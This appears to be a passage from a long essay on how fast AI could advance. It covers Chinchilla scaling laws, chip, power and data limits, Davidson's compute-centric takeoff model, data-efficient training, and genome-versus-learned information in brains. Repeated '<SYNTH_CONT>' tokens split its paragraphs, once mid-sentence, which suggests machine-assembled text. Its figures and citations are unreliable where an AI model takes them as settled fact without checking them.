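DeepMind researchers measured this cost in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results. Researchers call it the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model that the team built on the strength of these results:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

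$L$ is the pre-training loss, $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even the best possible predictor would have, since nobody can always guess a writer's next word. The term $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss from limiting the number of weights, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the extra loss from limiting the text. These two terms add up to the reducible loss. The constants $A$ and $B$ set their size, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine how quickly they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow.

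The 2022 exponents were $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. Halving the weights term therefore takes $2^{1/0.34} \approx 7.7$ times as many weights, and halving the text term takes $2^{1/0.28} \approx 11.9$ times as many tokens. Training compute is about $6ND$, so it rises by a factor of

$$7.7 \times 11.9 \approx 91.$$

The next halving costs another factor of 91, which makes more than 8,000 for the two.

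These exponents were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered most of the data from a published graph and found that the formula fitted the data badly. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding $\beta$ down from 0.2849 had made the errors worse. With their own exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, the increase in compute needed for a halving falls to a factor of about 49. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) assumed that the two exponents were equal and got 0.353, which gives a factor of 51.

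The form of the law is also only approximate. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found errors of several per cent when a model had far too much or too little text for its size. They removed most of the error by raising the reducible loss as a whole to a fitted power, which lets the benefit of extra text depend on the model's size. Their fitting runs used at most $4\times10^{21}$ FLOP, about 25,000 times less than a $10^{26}$ FLOP run. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla law's predictions get worse as the jump in compute grows. A factor of 49 is therefore a rough guide for the largest models.

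Even so, it shows how quickly the requirements grow. The table below starts from a training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP with 20 tokens per weight, which is about the best ratio under the corrected law. It assumes the run lasts 100 days, each chip sustains $4\times10^{14}$ operations a second, and each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking.

| Reducible loss | Training compute (FLOP) | Text (tokens) | Chips | Power |
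|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | $10^{26}$ | 18 trillion | 29,000 | 0.04 GW |
| One half | $4.9\times10^{27}$ | 120 trillion | 1.4 million | 2 GW |
| One quarter | $2.4\times10^{29}$ | 810 trillion | 69 million | 97 GW |

A large nuclear reactor supplies about one gigawatt. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the real power figures would be lower, but the second halving would still need 49 times as much computation as the first.

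The time each halving takes depends on how compute grows. If compute grows fourfold a year, as pre-training compute has recently, each halving takes a little under three years. If developers could add only a fixed amount of compute each year, the second halving would take 49 times as long as the first.

### Why loss is not the same as ability

A slow fall in loss doesn't necessarily mean slow progress in what AI can do. By the corrected law, the original Chinchilla model, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, had a loss of about 1.97, of which only 0.16 was reducible. Halving the reducible part would lower the total loss by 4% and take about $3\times10^{25}$ FLOP, slightly more than GPT-4 used. GPT-4 was far more capable than Chinchilla. Its further training explains some of the difference, but a small fall in loss can evidently accompany a large gain in ability.

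Models with the same loss can also differ greatly in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal pre-training losses but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability. Much of o3's gain came from reinforcement learning. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, which covers thousands of public models, likewise found that two teams with the same budget can produce models of very different ability because of what they do after pre-training.

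Researchers disagree about how far to rely on loss to track AI progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most AI methods merely harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor, so progress in prediction is what we should track. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, his counterpart at Anthropic, Kaplan (2026), agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but stresses that it leaves out reinforcement learning.

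OpenAI's figures support both of them. Pachocki published the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on code that OpenAI had kept out of training. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the losses of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pre-training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast.

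The faster trend counts against the view that rising costs will slow AI down. Under a fixed scaling law with steady growth in compute, the yearly fall in loss should shrink. OpenAI must have found better methods or data, or abruptly increased its compute, unless the trend is a measurement artifact. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that it might be, and OpenAI admits that the test set is small. Results from a few more models should settle whether the trend is real.

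### Chips and electric power

A better model usually takes more compute to run. With the corrected exponents, halving the reducible loss takes about seven times as many weights, so the same chips could run only about a seventh as many copies at the same speed. This is the closest thing in today's AI to Byrnes's learner that slows down as it learns. Developers weaken the effect by using only some of the weights for each token and by distilling large models into smaller ones.

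Training compute has grown partly because developers have devoted a rising share of the world's AI chips to their largest runs. That share can't keep rising once a single run uses most of the chips, and developers also need chips for research experiments and for serving customers. Once the share stops rising, growth depends on making more and better chips, and a new chip factory takes years to build.

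In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that training runs of about $2\times10^{29}$ FLOP would be feasible by 2030, limited most by electric power and then by chip production. That figure is close to the one in the last row of the table above. If the estimate is right, hardware allows nearly two more halvings this decade, and the case for a slow takeoff applies mainly if takeoff needs more than that.

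Developers haven't come close to this limit yet. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than $10^{26}$ FLOP, with reinforcement learning included. A commenter noted that the strongest models may have used more, since the statement covers only "most" of them. But a cluster of 100,000 chips could perform $3.5\times10^{26}$ operations in 100 days, so companies with such clusters could already train considerably larger models than the ones Anthropic described. Developers could immediately scale up an AI that reached human ability at $10^{26}$ FLOP, but they would have almost no room to scale up one that needed $10^{29}$.

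### How much text is left

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) report in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that compute for pre-training grows fourfold a year, while the amount of text on the web grows by about 3%. Under the Chinchilla law, the best amount of training text rises roughly with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year, and the supply of web text can't keep up with that for long.

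Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (2024) estimated the stock of usable public text written by people at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It gave an 80% chance that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. With the best balance of weights and text, the stock is enough for a training run of $5\times10^{28}$ FLOP, which Epoch AI expected in 2028. But developers often train smaller models on more text than this balance requires, because small models are cheaper to run. If they used five times as much text per weight, the stock would last until 2027. Meta had used about ten times as much for its 70-billion-weight Llama 3.

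Forecasts of this kind have been wrong before. In 2022 Epoch AI predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It later raised its estimate of the stock because carefully filtered web pages proved as useful as books and scientific papers, and because models can benefit from training on the same text several times. Allowing for repeated training alone multiplied the estimate by two to five, so 300 trillion tokens corresponds to perhaps 60 to 150 trillion tokens of distinct text. Developers who filter more strictly will run short sooner.

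Repeating training data helps less after the first few passes. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared repeated text with the same amount of new text. Training on Wikipedia articles twice did little harm, but heavier repetition made the model clearly worse, and the effect varied a lot between subjects. Developers can also stretch the supply of data by selecting it better. In small experiments for *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) found that the improvement in public datasets between 2019 and 2025 was equivalent to a twelvefold increase in compute.

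Developers can also keep enlarging the model without adding text, but the gains are limited. In the formula, infinitely many weights would remove the term $A/N^{\alpha}$ but leave $B/D^{\beta}$, which makes up about half of the reducible loss in a well-balanced model. Epoch AI calculated that the benefit would level off at the equivalent of about a hundred times more compute. The true benefit may be smaller. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that a shortage of text hurts large models more than small ones, an effect the Chinchilla law can't represent.

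Running out of public text would therefore slow pre-training without stopping AI progress. The gain from GPT-4o to o3 required hardly any new ordinary text, but it did require problems to train on, which someone has to supply.

### Expert work and training environments

Companies now pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write difficult problems, model answers and marking schemes. They also buy training environments, which are simulated workplaces, such as a copy of an online shop or an accounting system, where a model can practise tasks that a program can check. Surge AI, a supplier of expert data, reportedly had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024. In September 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in the following year.

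These are large sums, but in 2024 Epoch AI observed that leading companies spent far less on data than on compute, and expected the balance to shift if data became the bottleneck. So companies have room to spend more on data. An expert can write only a few problems an hour, though, and doubling the number of good problems takes roughly twice as many expert hours. If people had to write everything by hand, AI would again progress like Cyc. But models can already write many problems and environments, and a program can check some of the answers. Expert labour is therefore most likely to remain the limit in fields like law and management, where judging an answer takes as much skill as producing it.

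### Experience at the speed of the physical world

An AI can't learn some things from text or a simulator, such as how a particular alloy fails or how a new drug affects the liver. It has to wait for real-world results.

Suppose robots had to gather the 100,000 years of experience in Byrnes's example themselves. Ten thousand robots working 20 hours a day would take 12 years, and a million robots would take about six weeks. The delay depends on the number of robots, so faster manufacturing would shorten it.

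More machines don't help when each step depends on the result of the last. If a project needs $n$ experiments in sequence and each lasts a time $\tau$, the whole project lasts at least

$$T = n\tau.$$

Ten six-month experiments take five years if each depends on the result of the one before, however many laboratories are available. A more capable AI could reduce the number of experiments by choosing them better, and it might replace some with simulations, but it couldn't make a side effect that takes five years to develop appear any sooner.

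Models also learn less per token from long tasks. At 50 tokens a second, an hour-long attempt produces 180,000 tokens, but if the only feedback is whether the attempt passed or failed, the model gets at most one bit of information from it. In pre-training, the model gets feedback on its prediction of every token. Developers can score the intermediate steps of a long task, but only if they know which steps are good.

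These delays would hold back new medicines, materials and machines far more than mathematics or programming. The case for a slow takeoff is therefore stronger if takeoff means economic growth or advances in physical technology than if it means AI going from human to far greater intellectual ability.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

In 2023 Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published the most detailed attempt yet to forecast takeoff from such limits. He defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could readily automate all of them. His definition therefore leaves out any progress after AI reaches human ability.

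Davidson measured progress in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the quality of the software. One FLOP with good software might be worth ten with the software of 2020. For the largest training run,

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{software} \times \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\$} \times \$.$$

Since the three factors multiply, their growth rates add. The length of the takeoff is then roughly a distance divided by a speed:

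$$\text{takeoff time} \approx \frac{\text{tenfold increases still needed}}{\text{tenfold increases per year}}.$$

His best guess for the distance was four tenfold increases, or 10,000 times the effective compute, though he thought anything from one to eight was plausible. If only human investment drove progress, effective compute would at first grow by 0.7 tenfold increases a year. The rate would drop to about 0.4 when the largest training run could no longer take a bigger share of the world's chips. At an average rate of 0.5, the takeoff would last $4/0.5 = 8$ years.

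A fuller simulation with more bottlenecks stretched this to about 12 years. Letting AI do part of the research shortened it to about five. When Davidson ran the simulation many times with different assumptions, the median was about three years, and one run in ten took more than 12.

He explained his personal odds in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. They depended heavily on how much compute it would take to train human-level AI with the algorithms of 2020:

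| Median training requirement | Under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{36}$ FLOP (his estimate) | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| $10^{31}$ FLOP | 40% | 70% | 90% |

A lower requirement speeds up the takeoff for two reasons. First, the distance from 20% to 100% can't be larger than the distance from today's models to human-level AI, so it shrinks too. Second, if AI becomes very useful while the largest run still uses a small fraction of the world's chips, developers can cover much of the distance by buying or renting more chips. Davidson found it hard to get a takeoff longer than ten years unless the requirement was at least $10^{38}$ FLOP.

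He was unsure how much harder full automation is than partial automation. Human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, which suggests that a tenfold increase in training compute might be enough to get from one to the other. But machines have already taken over most of the work people did in 1700 and are still far from doing all of it. AI might similarly automate the tasks that suit it, such as those with plentiful data and easily checked answers, long before it could do the rest.

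Events since then favour the lower requirement. Davidson thought software efficiency was doubling about once a year. At that rate, $10^{26}$ FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to $2^6 = 64$ times as much compute with 2020 software, or about $6\times10^{27}$ FLOP. Even if software had improved tenfold every year, the equivalent would be only $10^{32}$ FLOP. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027. If they are roughly right, a requirement of $10^{36}$ FLOP was much too high, and Davidson's model implies a faster takeoff than he expected.

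In 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research group Forethought, estimated that once AI had fully automated AI research, there would be about a 60% chance of better software alone compressing more than three years of progress into less than one. They put the chance of it compressing more than ten years at about 20%. These odds cover a later period than the 2023 ones. They fit Davidson's earlier guess that going from human-level AI to superintelligence would take less than a year, because so much AI labour would suddenly be available for research. A model built around limits on compute thus gave fairly slow progress up to human ability and fast progress beyond it.

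The 2023 model includes software and compute but leaves out data and training environments. If good data runs short, takeoff would be slower than the model predicts, however many chips there are.

### Learning from less data

People learn to reason without trillions of words. Someone who hears or reads 20,000 words a day for 20 years takes in about 146 million words, or 190 million tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 80,000 times as much. This comparison somewhat overstates how efficiently people learn, since they also learn by seeing and handling things, and they inherit some useful structure from evolution. A language model also knows far more facts than any person. But people blind from birth become lawyers and mathematicians, so large amounts of visual data can't be essential to expert reasoning.

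An AI that learned as efficiently as a person would loosen every limit described above. It could master a field from a few textbooks. Each training run would process fewer tokens and so need fewer chips. A robot would need fewer attempts at a task, and a research system would need fewer experiments.

In 2025, Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens of web text, assuming unlimited compute. With ordinary settings, repeating the text or enlarging the model eventually made the results worse, because the model memorised passages instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere. They fixed this with stronger weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each update. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models improved the results further. They estimated that the standard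 method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the two techniques combined.

The gain was larger when they continued training an existing model on mathematics. Their method did better with 4 billion tokens than ordinary training did with all 73 billion. They also distilled eight small models into one that kept 83% of the benefit of averaging, so the finished system need not take much compute to run.

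Other researchers get more from a text by varying it. Xu and colleagues hid random words in the input during training, which helped as much as having about 1.3 times the data. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had a language model write up to 32 paraphrases of each document, which helped as much as having 1.48 times the data. Inserting explanations between the parts of a document raised this to 1.80. The model that wrote the added text had already learned from trillions of tokens, so some of the gain may come from knowledge it passed on, though the researchers give reasons to think this doesn't account for all of it.

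The largest general gain in data efficiency comes from an open research project, qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), which reports that a group of models trained on 100 million tokens matched a standard model trained on a billion. The group had 18 billion weights in total. For a billion tokens, the Chinchilla law recommends about 50 million weights, which would take $3\times10^{17}$ FLOP to train. A single pass of the group through its 100 million tokens takes about $10^{19}$ FLOP, some 36 times as much, and in practice such methods make many passes.

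These methods therefore use more compute to learn more from the same data. They help a developer who has spare chips and no more text, but they make a shortage of chips worse. A human brain learns efficiently from data without this extra compute, and nobody knows how to reproduce that.

It is also unclear how far the gains will carry over to leading models. Kim and colleagues' projections suggest that their gains persist with more text, but their experiments used tens of thousands of times less text than developers do. They trained their models on 200 million tokens, about what a person takes in by the age of 20. Even after the improvements, the models can answer some simple science questions but are nowhere near as capable as a 20-year-old.

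If the need for text doubles every year, a tenfold gain in data efficiency postpones a shortage by a little over three years. Matching human data efficiency would postpone it by about 16 years and leave a large surplus of existing text. Whether data limits make a takeoff slow therefore depends partly on whether efficiency improves gradually or suddenly. Progress would stay roughly on its present course if the improvement came as a series of fivefold and tenfold gains. A single discovery that closed most of the gap with humans would produce the sudden change that Byrnes expects from a better learning algorithm, and it could run on hardware already bought for today's less efficient methods.

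## How much information sits in the design and how much is learned

The instructions for growing a human brain fit in a genome of about 750 megabytes. Yudkowsky cited this figure in 2011, and Byrnes relies on the same fact to argue that intelligence has a fairly simple core. An adult brain seems to hold far more information than its genome, just as a language model's weights take up far more space than its training code. However, the exact proportions of designed and learned information are hard to determine from these sizes alone.

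### Counting the bits

The human genome has about 3 billion bases. Each is one of four chemical letters and so carries two bits:

$$3\times10^{9}\times2 = 6\times10^{9}\ \text{bits} = 750\ \text{megabytes}.$$

This figure is far too high as a measure of the brain's design. Only a small fraction of the genome's bases encode genes, and many genes build other organs or run the chemistry that every cell needs. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) therefore treats the figure as an upper bound.

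One way to estimate what an adult brain stores is to count synapses, the connections between neurons. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, looked for places in a rat's brain where one neuron connects twice to the same branch of another. These two synapses have had the same history of activity, so the difference in their sizes shows how precisely the brain sets a synapse's strength. A common estimate of 5 bits per synapse comes from this work. At that rate, $10^{14}$ synapses would store $5\times10^{14}$ bits, or about 60 terabytes.

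The number of bits per synapse and the number of synapses are both uncertain. Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, found only 2–3 bits when they measured the volume or area of the receiving side of a synapse, and 4–5 when they measured its length. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, collected published counts of 30 to 138 billion neurons, with 1,000 to 30,000 synapses each. At 2 to 5 bits per synapse, these counts imply 4 to 1,300 terabytes. The brain can also store information by changing which neurons connect. *Cellular computation and cognition* estimates that even a modest ability to rewire would add $10^{11}$ bits, or about 12 gigabytes.

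A very different estimate starts from how fast people take in information. According to Zheng and Meister, people can perceive and memorise at most about 10 bits a second, even in memory competitions. Someone who did this without sleeping for 100 years would acquire

$$10\times3.15\times10^{9} \approx 3.2\times10^{10}\ \text{bits},$$

which is just under 4 gigabytes. If that is right, the synapses have room for about 10,000 times as much as anyone ever learns.

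Other researchers contest the figure of 10 bits a second. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports about 39 bits a second for speech and roughly 10 million for the signals the eye sends to the brain. At that rate, the eye would send about 4,000 terabytes in a century. People can't report most of what reaches their eyes, but the brain might still use it to adjust its synapses. Zheng and Meister consider this possible but say nobody has convincingly explained how it would work.

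The sizes on the AI side are easier to find. *nanochat* (Willison, 2025) describes a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that trains a small chat model for about $100. Its roughly 8,000 lines of code cover every stage from preparing the text to running the finished chatbot, and they take up a third of a megabyte at one byte per character. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of a large model in July 2026. The 2.8 trillion weights fill 1.56 terabytes.

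| What is counted | Size | Source | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human genome | 750 MB | Zheng and Meister | Upper bound, since most of it does not specify the brain |
| Strengths of all synapses in an adult brain | About 60 TB | Bartol and colleagues; Zheng and Meister | 4 to 1,300 TB, depending on the number of synapses and the bits in each |
| What a person learns in 100 years | Under 4 GB | Zheng and Meister | Far too low if the brain learns from input that people can't report |
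| Code of nanochat | 0.33 MB | Willison | Leaves out the software libraries it calls on |
| Weights of Kimi K3 | 1.56 TB | Willison | Depends on how many bits the file uses per weight |

Kimi K3's weights take up 4.7 million times as much space as nanochat's code. The comparison is unfair because training a model of that size requires extra software to coordinate thousands of chips. But even if Moonshot AI's code were a thousand times as long as nanochat's, the weights would still take up 4,700 times as much space as the code.

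A person's learned content could be five to 80,000 times the size of the genome, depending on whether one counts a lifetime's input or the synapses. Counting only the part of the genome that shapes the brain would raise both ratios. Learned content is probably larger than the design in people too, but nobody can say by how much.

### Why file sizes mislead

A model's file size depends on the number of bits used for each weight. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the release, offers the weights in quantised form, meaning rounded to a few possible values, so the file uses about 4.5 bits per weight. At the more usual 16 bits, the same weights would fill 5.6 terabytes. A third-party version, *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit*, rounds them further and would need only about 0.9 terabytes.

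Most networks also have more weights than the finished system needs, and engineers can often delete 90% of them with little loss of accuracy. One participant in the 2020 exchange about architecture and content guessed that AlphaZero's network took up around 300 megabytes and could shrink tenfold without playing noticeably worse. But they doubted that the smaller figure was the fair one, because the only known way to get the small network was to train the large one first. Genomes raise a similar problem, since those of closely related species can differ greatly in size for no obvious reason.

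The design has the opposite problem, because a short program can rely on other things for much of its work. Nanochat relies on PyTorch for its calculations and on chips that took engineers decades to develop. Counting 100 megabytes of library code as part of its design would cut the ratio from 4.7 million to about 16,000. The genome also depends on things outside it, since it starts out in a working egg cell and its proteins fold according to the laws of chemistry, without any instructions for folding.

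People also keep most of their knowledge outside their heads. The 50 million books in Byrnes's example would come to about 30 terabytes of plain text, thousands of times what Zheng and Meister think a person can learn. A doctor who forgets a dose can look it up, but a language model without access to documents can give the dose only if it is stored in its weights. Kimi K3's weights are therefore closer to a compressed library than to one adult's memory, and comparing them with a single brain leaves out the knowledge people can look up.

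### How many bits a language model stores per weight

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by measuring how much a trained network remembers. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small transformers on random strings. Random strings contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. The amount it has memorised is

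$$\text{mem}(X,\theta) = H(X) - H(X\mid\theta),$$

where $H(X)$ is the number of bits needed to write down the data $X$, and $H(X\mid\theta)$ is the number still needed by someone who has the model $\theta$ and can use its predictions. As the researchers added data, memorisation rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so nearly all the extra precision went unused.

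When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text, the models memorised particular passages until they reached capacity, then began to replace those passages with general patterns. At a capacity of 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights can hold 29 billion bits. Meta trained a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens, or about 500 tokens for every bit it can hold. The model can't have kept most of that text, so most of what it learned must be general patterns.

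The figure of 3.6 doesn't hold in every experiment. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar method to random labels and got about 0.8. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, whose models stored about 2 bits per weight after training on each fact 1,000 times but only 1 bit after 100 times.

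Basareh and colleagues also dispute the usual view that a model needs weights in proportion to the number of facts it stores. They made up facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France", tuned the training settings much more thoroughly than earlier researchers had, and searched for the smallest transformer that could memorise every fact. Its width had to grow only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so it seems that a model could store many more facts with few extra weights.

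However, their models also needed an embedding table, which holds a separate list of weights for every person, place or thing. In the largest test, the model had to pick the right answer out of 16,640 for each of 49,920 facts. That takes 14 bits per fact, or 700,000 bits altogether. The network had only 4,617 weights, but the table had about 316,000. Counting both gives 2.2 bits per weight, close to what Allen-Zhu and Li found. The table grows in proportion to the number of things and cancels most of the saving.

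*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises the main results on how much networks can store as 2–4 bits per weight. At 2 to 3.6 bits per weight, Kimi K3 could store 0.7 to 1.3 terabytes. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates from networks that are thousands of times smaller, with a simpler structure and less heavily rounded weights. Still, it suggests that Kimi K3's 1.56-terabyte file isn't mostly empty space.

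### How a small genome can encode innate abilities

A short design might contain only a general way of learning, but it could contain more. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argued that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. Newly hatched turtles, for example, head for the sea. Barabási and colleagues (2023), in *Complex computation from developmental priors*, add that mice react to looming shapes and humans respond to face-like patterns even in the womb.

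Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that listing every connection in the human cortex would take at least $10^{15}$ bits, several hundred thousand times more than the genome holds. The genome must therefore contain rules for making connections. A rule can be very short. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size. But it wasn't obvious that rules like this could produce a network with a specific skill.

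Shuvaev and colleagues tested this with two artificial networks, a large one that performed a task and a tiny one that represented the genome. Each neuron in the large network had a label made of ones and zeros. The tiny network took the labels of two neurons and calculated how strongly they should connect. The researchers trained the large network briefly, adjusted the tiny network to reproduce its weights, rebuilt the large network from the tiny one, and repeated the cycle hundreds of times.

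A genome of 1,973 numbers could rebuild a network of 636,010 weights for recognising handwritten digits. The rebuilt network got 94% of new digits right before any further training, compared with 98% for a fully trained network and 10% for guessing. A network rebuilt from 613 numbers got 79%. In a video game, the rebuilt network played almost perfectly after roughly 3,500-fold compression. Accuracy fell more on a harder task, recognising objects in colour photographs, where the rebuilt network got 76% after 92-fold compression, compared with 89% for a fully trained one.

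These tasks are much simpler than anything that would bring about a takeoff, but they show that a very short description can encode a particular skill. The small size of the human genome therefore doesn't prove that the brain begins as a general learner. A good genome gave the photograph network a higher starting score but didn't make it learn faster. The network then improved along the same path as an ordinary one.

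Commenters on a conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether the genome's size limits the brain at all. One argued that it can't, because most of the genome is junk that evolution could have replaced with useful instructions. Another answered that junk is almost no burden to keep, whereas natural selection has to protect every useful instruction from harmful mutations. If the second commenter is right, the brain's design is compact partly because a longer one would accumulate harmful mutations.

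### One learning algorithm or many evolved mechanisms

Cannell, in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, contrasts two views of what the genome specifies. In the universal-learning view, the genome provides a learning algorithm, a system of rewards, a rough layout and a small library of simple circuits, and the brain learns everything else. In the opposing view, which the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby popularised, the mind resembles "a crowded zoo of evolved, domain-specific programs", each adapted to a problem such as recognising faces or avoiding predators.

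Cannell defends universal learning, and the best-known evidence for it comes from ferrets. In 2000, researchers rerouted the nerves from young ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That area developed the edge detectors typical of visual cortex, and the animals could use it to see, though not as well as usual. Some blind people who find their way by making clicks and listening to the echoes process these sounds largely in visual cortex.

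Cannell also argues from the limited amount of information a genome can hold. A worm's genome can specify each of the worm's few hundred neurons separately, but the first area of human visual cortex alone has about 200 million neurons. A genome of roughly fixed size can build an area that large only by repeating a pattern, so we can't infer how complicated the area's design is from its size.

Byrnes holds a similar view of the cortex. In 2020 he guessed that the innate differences between its regions (which ones connect and what settings each uses) might come to a few kilobytes of information. He stressed that he had very little confidence in this figure. The figure excludes the core learning algorithm, the reward system and various mechanisms outside the cortex, such as one that makes babies pay attention to speech.

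The main evidence for specialised modules is that the same areas appear in the same places in nearly everyone. Wiring could also explain this, since visual cortex may handle vision simply because the nerves from the eyes lead there. The ferret experiment shows that one sensory area can take over much of another's job, but not that the whole cortex starts out uniform. The ferrets' poorer eyesight could mean that the two areas differ from birth, though Cannell thinks that crude surgery might explain it equally well.

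Beren, a blogger who compares brains with machine learning, describes the brain as 10 to 15 large learned systems, each specialised for something like vision or memory, surrounded by a thin layer of innate machinery that sets goals and directs attention. In this account, the innate layer contains little of the brain's information but greatly influences what the rest learns. Beren also points out that the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. That makes it less likely that humans needed many new mechanisms to become intelligent, although the design they share with other primates might itself be complicated.

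The genome has room for a complicated design. If 1% of it specifies how the brain learns and behaves, that is 7.5 megabytes, which is more than 20 times the length of nanochat and enough for 750 separate mechanisms at 10 kilobytes each. The genome is too small to hold a large stock of innate facts, because the 25 million statements in Cyc, at 30 bytes each, would fill all of it. Its size is consistent with either one elegant algorithm or several hundred evolved tricks.

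### What a short design implies about takeoff

In principle, a short program leaves less room for many small improvements, and the person who started the 2020 exchange thought this would make a sudden leap more likely. But the limit is very loose. A thousand improvements of 100 characters each would take up less than a third of nanochat. Even a 500-line program, with about 20,000 characters, has room for a thousand 20-character changes, each long enough to alter a setting.

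In practice, short programs improve in small steps. *Train your own chatgpt*, a guide to nanochat by the software company Apidog, reports that an AI agent tested changes on small models in five-minute training runs, and that the best changes cut a larger model's training time from 2.02 to 1.65 hours. Kimi K3's design also looks like the result of many separate modifications. It has 69 layers with one kind of attention and 24 with another, and it sends each token to 16 of 896 specialised subnetworks. The code for these modifications would still be tiny compared with the weights.

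Cannell also argues that short solutions are exponentially easier to find. This holds for blind search, where every extra bit doubles the number of candidates, but neither evolution nor AI researchers search blindly. They modify something that already works, so their progress depends on whether the intermediate versions are any good, which we can't infer from the length of the final program.

A program's length also doesn't determine how much compute it needs. A program that plays perfect chess by trying every possible continuation would fit on one page, but no computer could finish running it. So the small size of the genome is not evidence for Byrnes's guess that a human-level AI could run on a gaming chip.

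The estimate of learned content is more relevant to that guess, because it bears on the objection that storing the brain's connections would take 100 terabytes. If Zheng and Meister are right that a person learns less than 4 gigabytes in a lifetime, then at 2 to 3.6 bits per weight, a network of 9 to 16 billion weights could store all of it and fit on a high-end gaming chip. The chip would still be too small if the brain needs its other synapses for calculation, which it may. But if most of them are redundant, the hardware for many human-level AIs already exists, and a better learning algorithm could spread as quickly as people could copy it.

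## Whether past AI progress came from algorithms, data or scale

Researchers can't say how much an undiscovered learning algorithm would improve AI, but they can try to estimate how much earlier discoveries did. Since 2012, developers have improved the design of neural networks, gathered better text and bought far more chips, usually at the same time. If a few ideas produced most of the gain, another could bring a jump, but if most of it came from cleaner data or bigger training runs, future progress depends more on how fast people can supply those.

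### How researchers measure software progress

The usual measure of software progress is a saving in compute. Suppose a model needs $C_0$ FLOP of training to reach some level of ability with the methods of one year, and only $C_t$ with the methods of $t$ years later. The average saving per year is

$$r = \left(\frac{C_0}{C_t}\right)^{1/t}.$$

A hundredfold saving over four years, for example, works out at $100^{1/4} \approx 3.2$ times a year.

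In a 2026 Epoch AI article, Anson Ho compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI that took about the same amount of compute to train but does much better on a broad test of knowledge. Older GPT models show how much extra compute a gain that large used to require. On that basis, software improved two- to fivefold each year.

Two models are weak evidence of a trend, so researchers also compare many. One method is to pick a level of ability, list the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and fit a line through the points. The other is to fit a statistical model that relates performance to compute and release date. Both methods lack good data because companies seldom publish their training compute and new models soon get nearly full marks on any given test.

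In 2024, Ho and colleagues applied the second method to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. It therefore fell by a factor of about 2.8 each year and about 22,000 over the whole period.

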